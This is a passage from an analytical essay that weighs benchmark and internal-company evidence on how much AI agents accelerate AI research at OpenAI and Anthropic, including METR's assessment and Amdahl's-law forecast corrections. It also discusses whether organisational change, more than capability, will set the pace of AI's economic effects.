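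METR's hours are those of skilled outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers. OpenAI's hours are "the estimated time a human would take". If the classifier's estimates assume an experienced OpenAI researcher, the two scales would differ even if performance were the same. Dividing Naam's ratio of 33 by 5 to 18 to correct for this leaves a gap of only two to seven times.

The November rates also count only tasks that the agent finished without help. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks in the six months to July involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, and both reports define success in the same way, agents succeeded on more than 70% of those tasks when successes with help are included, against 35% without help. Helping takes time, but a two-minute correction is short compared with a six-hour task. METR's tasks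 allow no help but come with complete instructions, whereas a researcher may type one line and expect to explain the rest later.

Other differences make OpenAI's agents look better than they are. Researchers presumably avoid delegating work that the agents are bad at, whereas METR gives every model a prepared set of tasks. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the rise could come from researchers choosing tasks better. Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better too, because results that are hard to check are more likely to be bad. The classifier may also rate the agents' work too highly, as the Center for AI Safety's AI judge did with freelance work.

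The ratio of 33 therefore reflects differences in whose hours count and how much help is allowed, as well as a real shortfall on messy work. Given how agents perform on incomplete instructions elsewhere, some shortfall would likely remain after correcting for the first two differences. But 33 is probably closer to an upper limit on the shortfall than to a central estimate.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

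The best evidence that forecasts have been too slow comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

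METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, so that some of the rise is catching up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. When Mythos Preview appeared, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested catching up and an unusually large increase in training compute as possible causes. But METR is confident that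 faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

The AI Futures Project's figure of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR calls that guess substantially uncertain, and METR had no comparison group of Anthropic researchers working without AI.

Readers have to trust METR more than usual because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, among other material. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Mowshowitz takes METR to imply that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence, but METR wrote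 that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra went further and wrote that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already.

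The assessment still measures progress only with benchmarks of well-specified tasks. But it covers the whole company's progress, which could not have doubled if review or planning had put a low limit on the gain from AI. So the result is good evidence about how much an AI company is held back by the work that benchmarks leave out, but weaker evidence that the resulting models are twice as useful to anyone else.

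### What this implies about review

By Amdahl's law, a 1.7-fold speed-up requires AI to save at least 41% of the working time each step of progress used to take. The true saving is probably larger, because researchers also wait for experiments, which depend on computing power. Review and other human work therefore made up at most about 59% of the old working time, unless AI sped up that work too.

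Anthropic's figures partly explain a saving of this size. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's ratings. If AI had fully automated 26% of the work and done nothing else, people would work 1.35 times as fast. The rest of the 1.7 would have to come from help with tasks that people still lead and from growth in Claude's share since August.

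The amount of code is a much less reliable guide. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), the first author on METR's original time-horizon paper, infers from this in a research note that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with this inference, which assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. On GitHub, a similar rise in code from interactive agents came with only 20% more releases.

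Even so, an eightfold increase in code is hard to reconcile with a rigid limit set by work other than coding. In the LessWrong discussion of Kwa's note, one commenter explained that if other work took half of people's time and had to grow in step with code, code output could at most double. For code to grow eightfold under that rule, other work could have taken at most an eighth of their time. More likely, AI sped up some of the other work, reviewers looked less closely, or much of the extra code mattered less.

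OpenAI has some direct evidence that AI is taking over work that benchmarks seldom include. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments, which is largely integration work. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts asking for technical help in a main internal channel also declined.

Judgement has been slower to change. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August. Researchers interviewed for the company's November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate important insights for Astra's successor. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

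METR similarly concluded that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong METR's case is.

### Three ways to correct a forecast

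A forecaster who accepts that benchmarks omit work can correct for this by adding a one-off delay, slowing the trend or imposing a ceiling. The three corrections give different dates from the same starting point. Without correction, a 27-hour horizon in November 2026 that doubles every 3.6 months reaches a working month (167 hours) in September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in October 2028.

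| Correction | Assumption | Reaches a month | Reaches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| One-off delay | The horizon on real work is always 12 times shorter | October 2028 | October 2029 |
| Slower trend | The horizon on real work starts at 27 hours but doubles every 207 days | May 2028 | May 2030 |
| Ceiling | AI can never succeed on more than 40% of real month-long tasks | Never | Never |

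The delay is one-off only if real work is harder by a constant multiple. Comparing METR's 27 hours with the fitted 50% horizon at OpenAI gives a multiple of 12, which delays any target by 3.6 doublings, or 13 months. Naam's multiple of 33 would make the delay 18 months.

A slower trend delays more distant milestones by more. In the table, it delays the working-month milestone by eight months and the working-year milestone by 19 months.

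In the ceiling example, six in ten month-long jobs depend on a decision or agreement that an AI can't get by itself. METR's tasks can't test this assumption because they are all self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration, as METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the limits of time horizons. Under this assumption, the AI succeeds on at most 40% of real month-long jobs, so its 50% horizon on real work never reaches a month, even if its benchmark horizon reaches a thousand years. If AI did the other 40% of the work instantly, the organisation would work 1.67 times as fast.

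Most of the evidence for a one-off delay comes from software. METR's comparison of messier and cleaner tasks and its maintainer study are both compatible with a constant gap, but they used older models and fairly tidy work.

OpenAI's data suggest both a delay and a somewhat slower trend. A 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026, doubling every five months, would reach a working month around mid-2029, almost two years later than the uncorrected forecast. If the 80% horizon grows as slowly as the fitted figures suggest, it would take until about 2041. Seven months of data can't support a forecast that far ahead, but the 12-year difference shows how much the date depends on the success rate people need.

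A ceiling would fit the lack of a detectable rise in completed work at Chen and Stratton's 718 firms and in total use of new apps. The evidence against a low, permanent ceiling comes from Anthropic. If METR's estimate is right, AI has already multiplied the pace there by about 1.7, the most that the ceiling in the example would allow. If the pace keeps rising in 2027, that will rule out such a low ceiling for AI companies, though ordinary firms could still be limited by one.

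### Organisations as the pace-setter

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan explain why ordinary firms might lag so far behind. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence would follow.

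If they are right, an accurate forecast of benchmark scores can lead to a forecast of economic effects that is years too early. A company that gets a better model still has to approve it, change who reviews what, decide who is responsible for mistakes and perhaps train people for different jobs. A better model doesn't shorten those steps much. The manufacturers that lost productivity when they first adopted industrial AI are one precedent.

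AI companies should be the exception, since they build the tools, choose their own procedures and employ people who want to use AI. Anthropic's acceleration is therefore compatible with the argument that organisations set the pace elsewhere. The doubling of merged pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied is also compatible with it, because that company had unusually few obstacles to adopting AI.

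The argument is weaker if the effects don't depend on existing organisations changing. A new company that builds its procedures around AI has no old ones to replace, and could take customers from firms that adapt slowly. AI could also do some of the reorganising, such as writing the security assessments or training the staff. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan may still be right about hospitals, courts and other institutions that newcomers can't easily displace, but too cautious about markets such as software, where a competitor can start with a few people and an AI subscription.
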